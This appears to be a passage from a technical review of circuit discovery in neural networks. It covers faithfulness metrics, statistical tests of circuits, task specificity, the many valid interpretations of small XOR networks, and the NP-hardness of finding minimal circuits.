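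Patching every edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, given that gradient methods only approximate it. One reason may be that it is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. Better estimates of individual effects, such as Zhang and Wang's, therefore don't necessarily give better circuits.

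The two measures can also favour very different circuits. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG with mixed inputs has a performance ratio of 3.20 and a distance of 0.04. No single set of circuits could get both scores, because a ratio of 3.20 means an average faithfulness of 3.20, which puts the average distance from 1 at 2.20 or more. A circuit can get a high ratio by leaving out parts that push the model towards the wrong answer, but it then doesn't accurately describe what the model does.

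*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods that three teams entered later in 2025. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the highest performance ratios in all three combinations it entered. Another recalculated the edge scores on many random resamples of the training examples and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its circuits usually matched the model closely, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Many of the best distances are now 0.01 or 0.02, so good methods are hard to tell apart on the easier tasks.

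### Networks with a known circuit

Faithfulness measures only whether a circuit behaves like the model. To test whether a method has found the *right* circuit, you need a network whose circuit you already know. Tracr produces such networks by compiling programs into weights, but these weights are much tidier than those of trained networks. Mueller and colleagues instead trained a network to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance.

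The last column of the table measures how well each method ranked that network's edges. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method got 0.81. Patching each edge got 0.28, so it usually ranked the true edges below the others.

This is good evidence that gradient scores contain information about the real circuit, but at 0.81 many edges are still ranked in the wrong order. The result also comes from one small network on one task, and a network trained to follow a specified circuit may be easier to analyse than one trained without that constraint.

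### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

A faithfulness of 0.87 doesn't tell you whether the circuit is good enough to believe in. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests with a definite pass or fail. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The test allows the circuit's chance to be between 40% and 60%.
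- **Independence.** After you remove the circuit, the rest of the network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong there. To get edges of the second kind, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
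| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the partial successes came from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

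A circuit can fail these tests and still be useful. For example, a circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail the equivalence test, because it would never score higher. In a less strict test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, so these two circuits clearly contain important parts of the mechanism.

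A pass in the equivalence or independence column means only that the test found no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real one.

### Does the circuit belong to the task?

The tests so far use one task at a time, so they can't distinguish a part that matters specifically for that task from one that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani therefore added two requirements. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same parts matter in different examples of the task, and *specific*, meaning that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

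They took 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and found the top 10% of parts for each example. A task's circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. If removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 on average, addition's specificity gap is 10 points. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
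|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, while those made of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. Removing the few neurons that did recur across examples still did a lot of damage to most tasks. The exception was the indirect-object task, where removing them had no effect on accuracy.

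In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP layers. A layer can hold thousands of neurons that do different jobs, so it isn't surprising that unrelated tasks use the same layers. In a preliminary test on one model, Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, hoping they would be both consistent and specific. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

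Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same group and 3.0% when they came from different groups.

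Attribution scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues also replaced the neurons' values and measured how much accuracy fell. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same group and by 2.5 points on tasks in other groups. The contrast was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the group and 2.0 points outside it.

The two papers' findings are mostly compatible, despite an apparent conflict. Both found that important neurons are fairly specific to the kind of task. In Li and Subramani's study, the only two tasks whose neuron circuits overlapped much were the easy and hard versions of the same science test, which fits Han and colleagues' groups. Han and colleagues also found that the three kinds of reasoning use different neurons in the same middle and late layers. Removing a whole layer would therefore damage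 all three, much as Li and Subramani observed.

Han and colleagues compared neurons ranked for whole tasks, so their overlaps can't show whether the same neurons matter from one example to the next. With an overlap of 12.9%, even related tasks mostly rely on different top neurons. These results are better evidence for regions of specialisation than for a separate, stable circuit for each ability.

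### Many circuits fit one network

If several circuits pass the same test, the test can't show which one the network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first listed every circuit in the network and kept the 85 that computed XOR on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

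A simpler network shows where so many interpretations come from. Two of its hidden neurons both compute x1 + x2, so each has the value 0, 1 or 2, and a third computes AND. If you count only 0 as "off", a neuron that computes x1 + x2 is an OR gate. If you count both 0 and 1 as "off", it is an AND gate. The network's output is "OR but not AND", so an interpretation works as long as it treats at least one of the two neurons as an OR gate. That can be the first neuron, the second or both, which gives three interpretations of the same network.

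Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm. They chose two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. They tested the matches with interventions. When a step in the algorithm was changed and the corresponding change was made in the network, both had to give the same answer. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

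As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but multiple interpretations remained. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections didn't single out one explanation either.

These counts overstate the problem for larger tasks in one way, because XOR has only four inputs and one output. A richer output can rule out more explanations, as the output scores did for the clock and pizza algorithms. But a language model has many more parts to combine. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

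If the goal is to remove an unwanted behaviour, it is reasonable to accept an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it is useful for predicting and controlling the network. This is less satisfying if the goal is to learn which algorithm training found, since two explanations that match the network perfectly may describe different algorithms.

### The smallest circuit is hard to find

Even with an agreed test, finding the best circuit may take too long. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This result applies when the circuit's depth, width and number of neurons must stay within given limits.

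A small construction shows why size makes the problem hard. Take a collection of sets that together contain some items. Build a network with one gate for each set, one for each item, and one output gate:

1. Every set's gate fires.
2. An item's gate fires if the gate of at least one set containing that item fires.
3. The output gate fires if every item's gate fires.

A circuit that keeps the output on needs every item's gate, plus enough set gates to cover all the items. Finding the smallest such circuit therefore means finding the fewest sets that cover every item, which is the NP-hard set cover problem.

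Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit is tractable under a weaker kind of minimality, where the circuit must fail without one particular neuron but may contain many others it doesn't need. Suppose you remove 1,000 neurons one at a time until none are left, and the output changes only once along the way. You can find the neuron responsible in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range you search. The neurons left just before its removal form a circuit of this kind.

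This hardness result, like the one about training three threshold gates, is about the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee in general that the circuit it finds is the smallest, but EAP-IG could still do well on language models. Guarantees may be possible for particular networks or weaker requirements, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

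### Missing structure or weak tools?

Some people think these results are messy because trained networks are not mostly made of circuits with separable parts. If they were, they argue, researchers should have found more such circuits by now. This view has some support. Circuits in GPT-2 failed tests that compiled circuits passed, and none of the units that Li and Subramani tried was both consistent and specific.

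The other side points to Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor, which runs programs and has separable parts. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three games still started. A little under half of the transistors had no effect, about as many stopped every game, and some stopped only one. No part of the processor is devoted to Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist might have called the transistors that stopped only that game "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors do simple operations, such as adding bits, which different games use in different ways.

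This is a useful warning about specificity. A processor's adder has a clear job, yet it would fail Li and Subramani's test because every program needs it. Shared MLP layers could contain similar operations, and Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be a strength of the models rather than a failure of the method. It might be better to look for the circuit that compares two numbers than for the circuit that answers a particular kind of question.

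But the processor had a structure to find because engineers designed it. Nobody designed circuits into a language model, so the comparison can't show that it has any.

To separate the two views, researchers could test their methods on networks that have a known circuit but are as messy as ordinary ones. For instance, they could compile a large program and compress it until its variables share dimensions, as Lindner and colleagues did with small programs. If a method recovered the circuit there but found nothing similar in a trained network of the same size, the trained network would probably lack that kind of structure. If the method failed on both, its failure on the trained network would be very little evidence that the structure was missing.

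We can also test an account of a trained network by using it to predict how the network will behave on new inputs and when new combinations of parts are removed. Someone who knows how the processor's adder works can predict what will go wrong if you cut two of its wires, even in a game they have never seen. If better tools produced short accounts that predicted these results accurately, that would favour the view that the structure was there all along. If accuracy improved only when the account grew almost as long as the list of weights, the network probably has no simpler parts to find.
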